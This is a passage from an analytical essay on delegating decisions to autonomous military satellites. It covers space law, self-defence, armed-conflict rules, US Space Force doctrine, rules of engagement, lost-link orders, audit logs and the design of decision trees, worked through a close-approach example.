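Due regard can be partly turned into engineering requirements. Suppose the communications satellite evades the visitor with a burn of 2.2 m/s in its direction of travel. By the formula for an early burn, it will be about 570 km from its original position one orbit later. Operators commonly keep geostationary satellites within about 0.1 degrees of an assigned longitude, or roughly 75 km, so it would drift through positions assigned to other satellites. A burn of the same size at right angles to the orbital plane would make it swing about 30 km north and south, with no lasting drift along the belt. An approval that limits only the size of the burn therefore does not fully address due regard. It should also require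 a path clear of catalogued objects and a second burn to bring the satellite back.

### Fault when software chose the manoeuvre

Article VII of the treaty makes a launching state liable for damage its space object causes to another party. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the article does not explicitly require fault and that its relation to Article VI is unclear. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, sets more detailed rules. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so a single satellite can have several launching states. Launching states are absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit, a launching state is liable only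 if the damage was due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible".

The Convention defines damage but not fault. Since software is not a person, a program's bad choice is not fault by itself, and a claimant must look for a failing in the conduct of the state or its people.

If the drifting communications satellite in the earlier example struck a third state's spacecraft the next day, that state could argue fault in three ways. It could allege careless preparation, because engineers never made the software check the satellite's path against a catalogue or because a commander approved the software without asking whether it did. It could allege a breach of due regard and treat that breach as the fault. It could also argue that a competent operator with the same data would not have chosen the burn. The defending state would answer that it was under threat, that it had tested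 the software properly, and that the other operator had not shared its satellite's position.

Comparing the software with a competent operator prevents a state from escaping liability by automating a decision. But it could also penalise a state that prepared its software carefully and was unlucky, and there is little agreement about what a competent operator does in such an emergency. Examining the preparation fits the Convention's wording better, because it assesses what people did. Using automation is unlikely to count as fault in itself. SpaceX's satellites made more than 200,000 automated avoidance manoeuvres in six months, and an operator who insisted on human approval and acted too slowly might now look careless.

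Whichever test applies, the outcome will depend on records of the software version, the sensor data, the onboard catalogue and the alternatives the program rejected. The Space Review proposes a tamper-proof log of every autonomous decision, which the chain of command would audit once the link returned. Such a log would help a state investigate itself, but the Convention does not require the state to give it to a claimant. Claims go through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. When a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009, neither government brought a public claim.

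One provision may suit opaque software well. If two satellites collide and damage a third state's property, the two launching states divide the compensation according to how much each was at fault. If nobody can establish that, they split it equally.

### Whether a close approach is an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council immediately. The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. Allies that share a satellite could therefore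 disagree about when it may act in self-defence.

Destroying a military satellite would very probably qualify as an armed attack. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough. Whether jamming qualifies is more contested. Stephens and Jarose report that in over 60 years no state has called the jamming of its satellite a use of force. The Woomera Manual concludes that jamming is unlikely to be one, but notes an exception in state practice for early-warning satellites, whose loss could look like the start of a nuclear strike. The lack of complaints from states is weak evidence, though, where governments have reasons to hide both their own jamming and their vulnerability to it. O'Meara (2025), in *Self-defence in outer space*, focuses instead on consequences on the ground, arguing that even a temporary loss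 of satellite navigation could cross the threshold if it disabled aviation or emergency services.

The visiting spacecraft in the close-approach case has damaged nothing so far. Some states hold that they may act against an *imminent* attack (one about to happen), but others dispute this. Military orders often use the related phrase "hostile intent". To apply either term, someone has to infer the spacecraft's purpose from its trajectory.

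An approach alone can't support that inference. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, points out that no rule limits how near one satellite may come to another, and that a state can present a military approach as peaceful. *Use of RPO Technologies in Outer Space in a Military Context* (2026) lists physical attack, electronic interference and intelligence gathering among the things a craft can do once it is close. Even observing the act may not reveal its purpose. In July 2020 a Russian satellite released an object into orbit. O'Meara recounts that the United States called this a weapons test, while Russia called it an inspection.

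The best argument for treating an approach as hostile is that a state that waits for proof may lose its satellite. Global Security Review's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations in the Legal Grey Zone* (2026) quotes a definition of co-orbital weapons as ones that enter orbit and then manoeuvre towards the target, so the approach is part of the attack. A satellite approaching from 10 km away at 5 m/s would arrive in 33 minutes, and could strike sooner if it carried a projectile. But if approaching were enough to prove hostile intent, other states could lawfully shoot at the American inspection satellites near geostationary orbit.

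Identifying the attacker is a further obstacle. O'Meara argues that a state must have a reasonable, objective basis for identifying who carried out an attack before it strikes that party's property. In *Oil Platforms*, the court found the American evidence that Iran had laid the mine suggestive but not conclusive, and the American claim of self-defence failed. A commander facing an unidentified visitor has even less evidence. If the visitor is visibly attacking, a defender who hits only the visitor can't hit the wrong object, whoever owns it. That is a good answer to the identity problem when an attack is in progress, but not when the attack is only inferred.

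Self-defence also has to be *necessary*, meaning that no reasonable alternative to force would work, and *proportionate*, meaning that the force used is no more than the defence requires. If a burn of 2.2 m/s would move the satellite clear of the visitor, disabling the visitor is hard to call necessary. The case for necessity would be stronger if the visitor followed the satellite through three evasions, because evasion would have failed and a derelict could not have followed the satellite.

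Brown (2020), a US military lawyer, proposes "defensive counteractions" to fill the gap between a hostile act and an armed attack. These would extend the existing law of *countermeasures*, the otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another stop breaking the law. He thinks that states under pressure will protect vital satellites anyway, and that a framework is better than having them pretend to have suffered an armed attack. Brown is candid about how governments behave, but his proposal is not yet law, and a commander should not pre-authorise an action on the assumption that it will become law.

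Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space, including operating satellites. The Woomera Manual does not extend this broad attribution to questions of force and armed attack, so Article VI alone would not allow a company's software to start a war on the state's behalf. This limit does little to protect a military customer, because if the company's software acts on a named commander's pre-authorisation, the act is the state's under the ordinary rules of attribution.

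### Lawful targets and debris in armed conflict

Once an armed conflict has begun, the attacker no longer needs to show that each enemy satellite is about to strike. The legal questions are then whether the target is lawful and what else the attack will harm. Most states accept that these rules apply in space, as does the Woomera Manual.

The rules cover *attacks*, which Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The Woomera Manual expresses doubt that jamming is an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, takes a wider view, in which disabling an object counts even without physical damage. For example, a false command could turn a communications satellite permanently away from the Earth, making it useless without breaking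 anything. Lawyers who require physical damage could conclude that the rules on attacks don't cover such an act.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage. Many satellites serve both armies and civilians. The Woomera editors conclude that a third party's civilian satellite can become a legitimate target through military use. O'Meara, applying the separate law of self-defence, advises states not to attack shared satellites at all, because their other users have not attacked anyone. His advice is safer for bystanders, but it would reward a belligerent that put all its military traffic on commercial satellites.

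A satellite's legal status changes with its use, which makes it difficult for software to determine. A program can compare a catalogue number with a list of approved targets, but a satellite may no longer belong on that list once a military lease ends. The UN register does not help, because it does not identify satellites as military or civilian, and some are missing from it. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Li (2025) finds the same problem with satellites that approach others, because the same craft can repair a satellite or attack it.

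*Proportionality* in this body of law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. (The law of self-defence has a separate proportionality test, which applies to the whole military response.) Debris makes the harm unusually hard to estimate. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007. O'Meara reports that more than 2,700 pieces remain in orbit and that fragments knocked a small Russian satellite out of its orbit six years later. Near geostationary orbit there is no air to bring debris down, so fragments from the visitor would threaten neighbouring satellites indefinitely.

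O'Meara thinks the law of self-defence rules out most, if not all, weapons that physically strike a satellite, except perhaps when a state's survival is at stake. The Woomera editors stress precautions rather than a ban. These include choosing the means that would do least harm to others, often a jammer or a strike on a remote ground station. Neither position supports letting software decide to break up a satellite in a crowded orbit, so the disagreement matters less to a designer than it may seem.

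The duty to take precautions also continues after approval. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. This duty falls on people, so a commander who pre-authorises an attack must arrange a way to meet it, such as a short expiry time, a channel for cancelling the attack, or sensors that can detect the change. If the link is down and the sensors measure only distance and speed, only the expiry time will work.

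### Article 36 and the duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state designs its own procedure and may keep the findings secret. No international body checks the result.

The article binds the more than 170 parties to the protocol, among them Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Japan, China and Russia. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it, and India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either. American forces must review weapons under their own rules, a requirement that New Space Economy, a trade publication, attributes to the Pentagon's Law of War Program directive. The ICRC argues that every state has a duty to review, because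 a state can't avoid illegal weapons without checking its new ones. Sceptics reply that too few states conduct reviews to show that states accept such a duty.

On a narrow view, the review doesn't cover software that moves a satellite out of danger, because the maneuver injures nobody and damages nothing. On a broad view it does, because a "method of warfare" includes the way a force selects its actions, and the program that plans an evasion may also be able to plan an interception. A sensible rule would require a review if the software can choose an action that affects another spacecraft. Software that can respond by jamming would then need a review, while software limited to burns into clear space would not.

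A reviewer needs to know what a system will do, which is difficult with an agentic one. According to New Space Economy's summary of a 2026 ICRC paper, the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. This concern applies much less to a fixed decision tree with one named target than to an agent that writes new branches. New training data or a wider list of targets can make an earlier review obsolete, so the approval should name the software version it covers.

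### Four responses to the visitor

The table shows how these rules apply to the visitor in peacetime. *Disabling* here means ending the visitor's ability to function, for instance by damaging its electronics.

| Response | Main peacetime duty | Is it a use of force? | What someone must establish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away | Due regard for neighbouring satellites | No | The new path is clear and the satellite can return |
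| Warning | Very little | No, but it may be an unlawful threat of force | The message is accurate |
| Jamming | Due regard, consultation and radio rules | Unlikely, though serious effects could change this | The visitor's state acted unlawfully first, or there is a right of self-defence |
| Disabling | Due regard and consultation, plus the ban on force | Almost certainly, if it causes damage | An armed attack, its author, and the lack of a workable alternative |

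Moving away is the easiest response to approve, because it requires no conclusion about whose craft is approaching or why. A warning is nearly as easy, because a commander can approve the wording in advance, such as a notice that the satellite will manoeuvre at a given distance. A lack of reply is weak evidence of intent, since the owner may not be listening or the craft may no longer be working.

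Jamming is difficult to justify in peacetime, even though it is reversible. Breaking Defense reports that legal scholars consider peacetime jamming of satellites unlawful. This is compatible with the Woomera conclusion, because an act can break the law without being a use of force. Jamming could qualify as a countermeasure only if an identifiable state had already committed a wrongful act, and a close approach may not be one. Jamming is also dangerous in practice, because if it cuts the approaching spacecraft's command link, the operators can no longer call the craft back and its software is left to carry on alone.

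Disabling the visitor fails the peacetime check on the known facts, because nobody knows whose it is, it has done no damage, and the satellite can still move. If the visitor belonged to an enemy's armed forces during an armed conflict, disabling it could be lawful even if its trajectory were the same. It would be a military objective, and a commander could attack it without waiting for it to approach, subject to the limits on debris and civilian harm.

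### Which judgements sensors can test

A satellite can measure distance, closing speed and the state of its own link, and it can calculate whether a planned burn would take it within 5 km of a catalogued object. It can't measure whether an armed conflict exists, whether harm is excessive, or what the owner of an approaching spacecraft intends.

Those who favour written conditions point out that people also judge intent from indirect signs. An officer with 35 seconds to decide sees the same track as the software, and may be tired or frightened. Lawyers who draft conditions weeks ahead can argue about them, test them on past approaches and choose the more cautious option when in doubt. The same facts will then produce the same response, whoever is on duty.

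The argument against listing conditions in advance is that the list may leave out relevant information. The law expects a commander to decide in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. If a foreign ministry telephones to say that its satellite is out of control and drifting, a duty officer would understand at once, but a program whose conditions cover only distance and speed would treat the satellite as it did before the call. An adversary who learns the conditions can also stop just short of meeting them.

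When a mistake would only waste fuel, measurable conditions can be enough for the software to act. For the use of force, they work better as reasons to refuse, so the software should not act if the target is not on the list, the approval has expired, or debris is likely. Passing all those tests would not establish hostile intent, which a person would have to judge. The satellite can store whether an armed conflict exists as a setting, provided that a named authority sets it and it reverts to "peacetime" if nobody renews it. An enemy who jams the link for long enough could then switch off a wartime authority, but the opposite default would leave the satellite on its wartime setting after the fighting had stopped.

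## Writing the delegation into doctrine and rules of engagement

The conditions under which a satellite may act alone are not binding until somebody puts them in an order. Doctrine is only guidance, so it cannot make them binding. Rules of engagement can, but they cover the use of force, and much of what a threatened satellite might do, such as turning a sensor or moving aside, is not force. The American texts show how these documents fit together, and one of them is central to the argument over whether doctrine must change before an agentic system flies.

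### Mission command and conditional authority

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Doctrine Publication 6-0, Mission Command* (2024) is the closest thing to a doctrine for delegating decisions in space. Under *mission command*, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The Space Force adopted this approach because it had inherited a Cold War habit of making nearly all decisions at the top. Centralizing decisions this way is slow, makes a few headquarters attractive targets, and fails when an enemy cuts communications.

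A commander can delegate a particular action by granting a *conditional authority*, which permits a subordinate commander to act if a stated condition is met, such as a particular threat appearing or a set time passing. Staff prepare the action beforehand as a *pre-planned response* or a *pre-approved activity*. The Space Force's examples of triggers include severe solar flares, malware attacks and "indications of hostile intent against a spacecraft".

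The same publication distinguishes two ways of controlling forces. *Positive control* needs accurate tracking and continuous communication with the spacecraft, while *procedural control* relies on orders and procedures agreed in advance. Jamming ends positive control but not procedural control, so the doctrine already has a category for a satellite that is out of contact.

One worked example comes close to a delegated decision. A military communications satellite must pass four other spacecraft on its way to a new position. The commander can set a keep-out zone around other objects and let the crew design any flight path that stays outside it. She also lets the satellite transmit within certain longitudes without further approval, which the Space Force calls a *permissive* measure. Where its signals might interfere with another satellite, she can impose a *restrictive* measure, which requires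 the crew to get approval first.

A crew flies the satellite in this example, though a programmer could easily turn the keep-out zone and the longitude limits into code. Throughout the publication, people pass authority to other people, either "subordinate commanders" or Guardians (the service's name for its members). Technology appears as a means of moving information, never as a possible recipient of authority.

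### The complaint about Doctrine Document 1

*Space Force Doctrine Document 1, The Space Force* (2025) describes the U.S. Space Force's purpose, organisation and methods in general terms. One criticism, published in The Space Review, is that it defines orbital and electromagnetic warfare but "completely bypasses" authority for autonomous systems. This is accurate about the text, which has no passage on artificial intelligence or on decisions made aboard a spacecraft, and no entry for autonomy in its long glossary.

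The broader charge, that American doctrine leaves commanders unprepared, is weaker. Doctrine Document 1 lists conditional authorities among the tools that let Guardians decide quickly enough, and the mission-command publication, which the Space Review article never mentions, gives the details. Doctrine Document 1 also says that pulling a decision upwards in exceptional cases is "far easier" than handing it down during fast-moving operations, which is a good reason to settle delegations before a crisis.

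The document also separates command from *battle management*, which includes sorting targets, pairing them with weapons and controlling fire. Battle management "does not require command authority" because it carries out directions that commanders have already given. This is a good argument that software needs no authority of its own to sort targets and pair them with weapons. It is a poor one for firing, because the same passage calls for "critical thinking" during execution, evidently by people.

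Even a revised Doctrine Document 1 could not do everything The Space Review proposes for it. The Space Force trains and equips units and writes their doctrine, but those units operate under combatant commanders, the officers who run American military operations in a region or in space. If the Space Force added a 25 km threshold to its doctrine, that would not give any satellite permission to move, because permission has to come from the operational chain of command.

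### Frameworks, orders and standing rules

The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025), a framework for planners, came out two weeks after Doctrine Document 1. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it lists orbital strikes, strikes on the ground and attacks on communication links as offensive options, and escort and counterattack as forms of active defence. According to Military Times' *New Space Force warfighting framework sharpens weaponization plans* (2025), Lieutenant General Shawn Bratton, then the service's head of strategy and plans, said the framework changed neither policy nor the rules of engagement. Planners can therefore learn which actions are available from it, but not who may order them. Bratton told Defense One (2025) that the service would "ask for authorities and the president will either delegate them or not".

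The Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on artificial intelligence (25-1) is written for airmen. The Space Force has its own hierarchy of doctrine, so a space commander may find the note useful but can't treat it as her service's guidance.

The newest and most practical text is the U.S. Space Force's *United States Space Force Command and Control* (2026), a guidance memorandum dated 26 June that, unlike doctrine, is mandatory. Each unit must put one office in charge of its mission-type orders, the orders through which mission command works. That office must obtain a legal review, document the commander's approval, keep an archive, and plan four routes for sending orders out, from primary to emergency. The chapters on orders and reports contain nothing about decisions by software. Still, an order that let a satellite move by itself would have to pass through the same office, which would give a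 lawyer and a commander the chance to refuse it. The memorandum lapses after a year, or sooner if a permanent instruction replaces it, so anyone relying on it should check what is in force.

The Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, apply to all US forces. The unclassified part dates from 2005, and the enclosure on space operations is secret. Unit commanders have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated *hostile intent*, which the rules define as the threat of imminent use of force. Commanders judge whether the use of force is imminent, which need not mean immediate, based on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time.

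That last requirement is hard for a satellite to meet when acting alone, because it can't receive intelligence reports or neighbouring satellites' images while its link is down. Software that judges intent from onboard data would apply a much narrower test than the rules require. The duty of self-defence also belongs to the unit commander and does not pass to the satellite when the link is lost.

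### Whether doctrine has to change first

Armagno and Crider want agentic systems fielded quickly. They expect space superiority to go to whichever nation fields them first, and warn that China is spending billions to do so. Armagno is an executive partner at Elara Nova, a space consultancy, and Crider is one of its founding partners. Such a firm is likely to gain if armed forces buy these systems quickly. Crider made a similar case while moderating the panel in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), saying that competitive advantage was shifting from platforms to the speed of decisions.

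A race is a good reason to build and test quickly but a poor guide to which decisions a satellite should take, since a rival's satellites may be fast and wrong. Armagno and Crider's safeguard, that humans keep the ultimate decision within the kill chain, also depends on how much that decision involves. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the Canadian disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares, criticises a future in which battlefield agents need humans "only for a final approval". Project Ploughshares has a cause to advance but no commercial interest. It sees danger in nearly the same arrangement that Armagno and Crider consider a safeguard. INSS's *Losing the Loop* suggests how to judge between these views. Operators may keep the authority to decide but lose the time to think as the pace of operations increases. The value of a final approval therefore depends largely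 on how much time and information operators have when they give it.

The Space Review's article recommends that doctrine define thresholds and responsibility before 2027, with limits built into the hardware and logs that the chain of command can audit. It also recommends a framework called AUTHREX, whose promoters would benefit if the Space Force adopted the idea. The article's most persuasive point is that designers are making choices now, operators hope to turn demonstrations into working missions by 2027, and nobody can easily fit a hardware lock to a satellite already in orbit. A contract can require a lock without any change to doctrine, but doctrine would add consistency, so that nine acquisition executives do not buy systems built on different ideas of authority.

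Others would grade authority by function and consequence. Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that having some autonomous functions does not make a system autonomous as a whole. In a second part of its series, INSS sets out levels of autonomy and describes human judgement moving from the moment of action into design and policy as the level rises. Its remedies for highly autonomous systems include testing before deployment and limits in doctrine. INSS is part of the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, and has no product to sell.

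Grading fits the wide range of decisions a satellite faces, but an agent can combine functions that were graded separately. A commander might let a satellite turn its sensors towards a visiting spacecraft and also let it move to keep a safe distance. An agent that used both permissions could follow the visitor and study it, which amounts to close inspection and is far more provocative than either action alone. The grades therefore have to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones.

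A fourth view holds that existing doctrine is enough. Bratton comes closest to it when he says of rules of engagement in space that "there's nothing different here", but he was talking about military operations in general, not autonomous software, and he was speaking for a service that wants more authority. CSIS, a think tank whose donors include defence companies, also wants commanders to have more authority over some counterspace weapons. It says powers held at very high levels are difficult to build into rules of engagement.

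One can argue for this view from the mission-command publication. The commander decides in advance that an approach inside a certain distance justifies a certain burn. A lawyer reviews the order, and staff turn it into a pre-approved activity. If the link fails, procedural control takes over, and a permissive measure makes further consultation unnecessary. When the satellite fires its thrusters, it carries out a decision that a person has already made. Warships have used this principle for decades. Their automatic guns fire at incoming missiles once the captain has enabled them, and they need no authority of their own because the captain holds it.

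This is convincing for a fixed decision tree, but much less so when an agent chooses between turning, moving and jamming. Somebody then has to exercise judgement at the time, and the U.S. Space Force assigns that judgement to Guardians. Its approach assumes that commanders assess their subordinates' competence, come to trust them, and rely on them to abandon a plan that no longer serves its purpose. Testing can replace the assessment of competence, but the publication does not explain what would replace the trust or the reliance on subordinates to abandon such a plan.

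All four camps accept that a person must answer for the outcome and that somebody must set limits beforehand. They disagree on whether software may itself be given conditional authority or may only carry out a commander's choice, and on whether such a system should fly before that question is settled. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises a difficulty for every camp. American policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, but it provides no mechanism within the system to ensure that a person exercises that judgement before the action is complete. A new paragraph of doctrine would not provide one either.

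An order is enough to authorize a single evasive burn, so doctrine does not need to change first. For an agent that selects among responses, doctrine ought to settle whether software can hold conditional authority, because otherwise each commander will answer differently. However, the Space Force describes its doctrine as a collection of best practices, and nobody yet has much experience with agentic satellites. Waiting for a complete doctrine would delay gaining that experience, while short-lived orders for low-consequence decisions would provide some.

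### Who answers, and in what circumstances

An order that delegates a decision to a satellite needs several things that an order to a crew can leave out, including a named commander. A communications satellite may serve several commands that don't always value it equally. In one of the U.S. Space Force's examples, a commander accepts the risk of losing a spacecraft tomorrow to protect troops in a critical battle today, but another commander who depends on the same spacecraft disagrees. An intelligence agency is also concerned because defending the spacecraft would reveal sources and methods. People resolve such disputes by passing them up the chain of command, sometimes as far as national leaders. A satellite that has lost its link can't do that, so the commands have to resolve them before the order takes effect.

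The delegation order should name a post and the officer who holds it. If it names only a headquarters, each command can claim after a bad manoeuvre that another had accepted the risk, and nobody will be sure who can withdraw the permission. The order should lapse when the named officer leaves unless the successor signs it again, because the successor would otherwise inherit responsibility for an order they may never have read.

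The order also needs separate conditions for peace, crisis and armed conflict, because a single set of numbers would make the satellite move either too readily in peacetime or too late in war. In peacetime the commander might have the satellite wait until the visitor is 25 km away, since most visitors are harmless and every false alarm uses fuel. In a crisis she might move the trigger out to 35 km and accept more false alarms, because the same 10 km clearance would then take a burn of 1.5 m/s instead of 2.2 m/s. In an armed conflict she might permit a second burn.

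Crisis is the difficult case because it has no legal definition and begins when a responsible authority declares it. The declaration may not reach a satellite whose link is already down, so the peacetime numbers have to be good enough for the first hours of a crisis too.

### Loss of link, expiry and recall

Every satellite has some default response to losing contact. If the order doesn't specify that response, the author of the flight software has in effect made a command decision by choosing it. Many satellites eventually enter a *safe mode*, in which they turn their solar panels towards the Sun, switch off non-essential equipment and wait. Engineers designed this behaviour for faults, and during a close approach it would interrupt the communications service and leave the satellite in the approaching spacecraft's path.

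The default should also set how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. If the limit is too short, the satellite will start acting alone after a missed antenna booking, and if it is too long, the satellite will still be waiting when it should be moving. A sensible sequence would be to try the backup receiver, send a distress message by any other route, wait for a stated time, and only then use the delegated authority.

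A commander cannot withdraw the permission while the link is down, so the order also needs an expiry time set by the satellite's own clock. Suppose the control centre renews the permission every hour and the evasive burn comes 83 minutes after jamming begins. In the worst case, jamming starts just before a renewal, when the last one is an hour old. Each renewal must therefore last at least 60 + 83 = 143 minutes for the permission to still be valid at the burn.

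The expiry time should reflect how long the commander is willing to go without being able to change her mind. If each renewal lasted only two hours, the satellite could lose its authority 23 minutes before it needed to move, and an adversary who knew the schedule could time its actions to cause this. If each renewal lasted a month, the satellite might still be following a crisis order weeks after the crisis ended.

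### Records for later review

The memorandum of June 2026 requires units to keep their orders, so a reviewer can find out what the commander permitted. A second record, kept on board, is needed to show what the satellite did with that permission. The Cipher Brief advises buyers to demand that software log why it chose one course of action over another, and warns that "the algorithm made a choice" will be a poor legal defence after an accident. With a language model, a written explanation isn't enough, because the model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. The log also needs to include the order in force and each command that the runtime guard blocked, along with the data that a liability claim would require.

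The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes software that applies rules people wrote months earlier and acts within milliseconds, before any accountable person can reconstruct the decision. That speed makes a log more necessary, because nobody will have watched the decision happen. Without a log, a reviewer can't tell a bad rule from a faulty sensor, and the commander has no evidence for deciding whether to renew or end the delegation.

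Existing reporting deadlines do not fit maneuvers that a satellite makes on its own while jammed. For significant incidents, the U.S. Space Force requires a report by telephone or chat within 15 minutes of the incident and a fuller one within an hour of it. If a satellite moves 83 minutes into a three-hour jam, its operators may not learn of the burn until the jam ends 97 minutes later, after both deadlines have passed. An order that delegates such a burn should set reporting deadlines that start when anyone on the ground first learns of it.

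### Allies and crews

A *caveat* is a restriction that a government places on the use of its forces or equipment in an allied operation. Shared satellites make caveats likely. Australia, for instance, paid for one of the satellites in the US military's Wideband Global SATCOM network in return for a share of the whole network's capacity. If an ally bars its equipment from jamming operations, its liaison officer can object in the control centre. Software will go ahead unless someone has written the caveat into its conditions. The U.S. Space Force lists the loss of partners' support among six categories of risk that commanders should weigh, and a satellite that violated a caveat could cause that loss in one action.

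The simplest remedy is to apply the strictest caveat to everything on the satellite, but then one cautious government could block a response that all the others want. Attaching each caveat only to the equipment it concerns is fairer but takes more engineering. Secrecy complicates both approaches because an ally cannot consent to conditions it is not allowed to read. Doctrine Document 1 names over-classification as a barrier to working with partners.

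Finally, crews need training for behaviour that is correct but unexpected. Suppose jamming ends after 100 minutes instead of three hours, and the operators find their satellite 2.2 km out of position and moving steadily away from its orbital plane. To someone who has never seen the evasion, this looks like a stuck thruster, and the natural response is to reverse the movement, which would send the satellite back towards the visitor's path. But training can also lead crews to assume that every odd movement is deliberate, and so miss a genuine fault.

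The mission-command publication describes a case from 2023 in which a satellite was firing its thrusters to settle into a new position, but the burns were having the opposite effect. One Guardian, who had operated that type of satellite for eighteen months, recognised the problem at once, cancelled the next burns and took corrective action before the satellite automatically entered an emergency state. The crew commander, who knew the spacecraft less well, let the Guardian lead. Operators can only spot a faulty burn that quickly if they know how the satellite normally behaves. With an agentic system, that means practising with its evasive manoeuvres in a simulator until they are familiar.

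### A rule for the close approach

The following rule is invented but uses language typical of rules of engagement. Italics mark the words that software cannot check as they stand.

> If the command link is *lost* and an *unidentified* spacecraft shows *hostile intent*, the satellite may take *necessary* evasive action against an *imminent attack*, without *endangering* other spacecraft, until its commander *resumes control*.

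Moving aside isn't a use of force, so a commander could equally put this permission in a manoeuvre control measure, which the Space Force lists alongside rules of engagement as a form of procedural control. The permission would be translated in the same way. The numbers in the table were chosen for this example and are not a standard.

| Wording | What the software can check | What the check misses |
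|---|---|---|
| Lost | No valid command for 20 minutes on either receiver | Whether the cause is jamming or a fault on the ground |
| Unidentified | The track matches no object in a catalogue less than 48 hours old | A friendly craft that has just manoeuvred |
| Hostile intent | Nothing. As a substitute, five measurements over ten minutes all predict a pass within 10 km | The purpose of the approach |
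| Necessary | One burn, no larger than 10 km of clearance requires and never above 2.5 m/s | Whether waiting would have been enough |
| Imminent attack | The object is within 25 km and still closing | A laser or projectile used from farther away |
| Endangering | For 24 hours, the new path stays at least 5 km from every catalogued object | Objects missing from the catalogue, or ones that move |
| Resumes control | A valid command arrives and cancels the permission | Whether the sender has understood the situation |

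The software would also check that the named commander's order had not expired.

In the three-hour jam, the link counts as lost after 20 minutes, when the visitor is 44 km away. Eighty-three minutes into the jam, the visitor reaches 25 km, and the satellite makes its 2.2 m/s burn at right angles to its orbital plane. If the visitor stays on its straight path, it passes about 10 km away roughly 70 minutes later. The link returns 27 minutes after that.

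A burn at right angles to its orbital plane makes the satellite swing out and back, so it passes through its original position about 12 hours later. The operators have just over ten hours to find out whether the visitor is there and decide what to do. Stopping the swing takes a second burn of the same size, which brings the total to 4.4 m/s. Operators typically use about 50 m/s a year to hold a geostationary satellite against north–south drift, so a false alarm uses about a month's worth of that fuel.

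"Hostile intent" is the hardest phrase to translate, so the table replaces it with two conditions, that an object is missing from the catalogue and that it is coming too close. The satellite will move away from any object that meets both, whether it is an attacker, an inspection craft or a friendly satellite that has lost control. That is acceptable for an evasive burn. In a rule that permitted jamming, however, hostile intent is what justifies the action, and removing the phrase would let the satellite jam anything that drifted near. If a drafter cannot replace a word without changing what the rule permits, the decision should stay with a person.

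An adversary that knew these numbers could hold at 26 km indefinitely without triggering the burn. It could also let the satellite move and then follow it. The satellite would by then have used its one burn, so it could only record the pursuit and keep trying to report it.

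## Building the decision tree and the limits around it

The rule for the close approach is precise enough to program, but engineers could build it in several ways that differ in how much anyone can verify before deployment. A lawyer could read a fixed list of conditions in an hour, whereas a language model that writes its own plan has no comparable text to review.

### Trees that people can read

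In a fixed decision tree, the software answers one question after another until it reaches an action. The rule for the close approach has eight yes-or-no checks, including whether the order has expired, which give 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of answers. Engineers can test all of them on a laptop and show that the software fires the thrusters for only one. No other design offers such a strong guarantee with so little testing, but the guarantee covers only the logic, not whether 25 km was a sensible threshold or whether the range sensor was working.

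A single pass through the tree also gives an answer for only one moment, while the approach lasts more than two hours. A *behaviour tree*, a design common in robotics and computer games, handles this by re-evaluating its nodes every cycle, perhaps once a second. Each node returns success, failure or "still running". A *sequence* node runs its steps in order and stops at the first failure. A *fallback* node tries options in order until one works, for example the main receiver, then the backup receiver, then the lost-link routine. If the main receiver recovers, the first option succeeds in the next cycle and the satellite leaves the lost-link routine without needing a special branch.

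Repeated evaluation can also interrupt an action halfway. A 3,000 kg satellite with 20 newtons of thrust needs 330 seconds to change its speed by 2.2 m/s. If measurement noise moves the visitor's measured range back and forth across 25 km, a badly written tree will start and stop the burn at each crossing. Half the burn would give little more than 5 km of clearance. The usual remedy is to let a burn finish once it has begun, unless a person or a fault stops it. People can still read every node of a behaviour tree, but they have to check sequences of cycles as well as combinations of answers, which takes much more work.

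### Controllers trained in simulation

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. The resulting controller, called a *policy*, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. People write the scoring formula but not the rules the policy follows.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented flight of such a policy, from the University of Würzburg. On 30 October 2025, the team's network turned InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a commanded orientation. Every second, the network received 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the speeds of the satellite's three reaction wheels, and returned the torque for each wheel. A reaction wheel turns a satellite by accelerating in the opposite direction. Each calculation took 38 milliseconds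 on a 40 MHz microcontroller, and the satellite settled within one degree of its target after 114 seconds.

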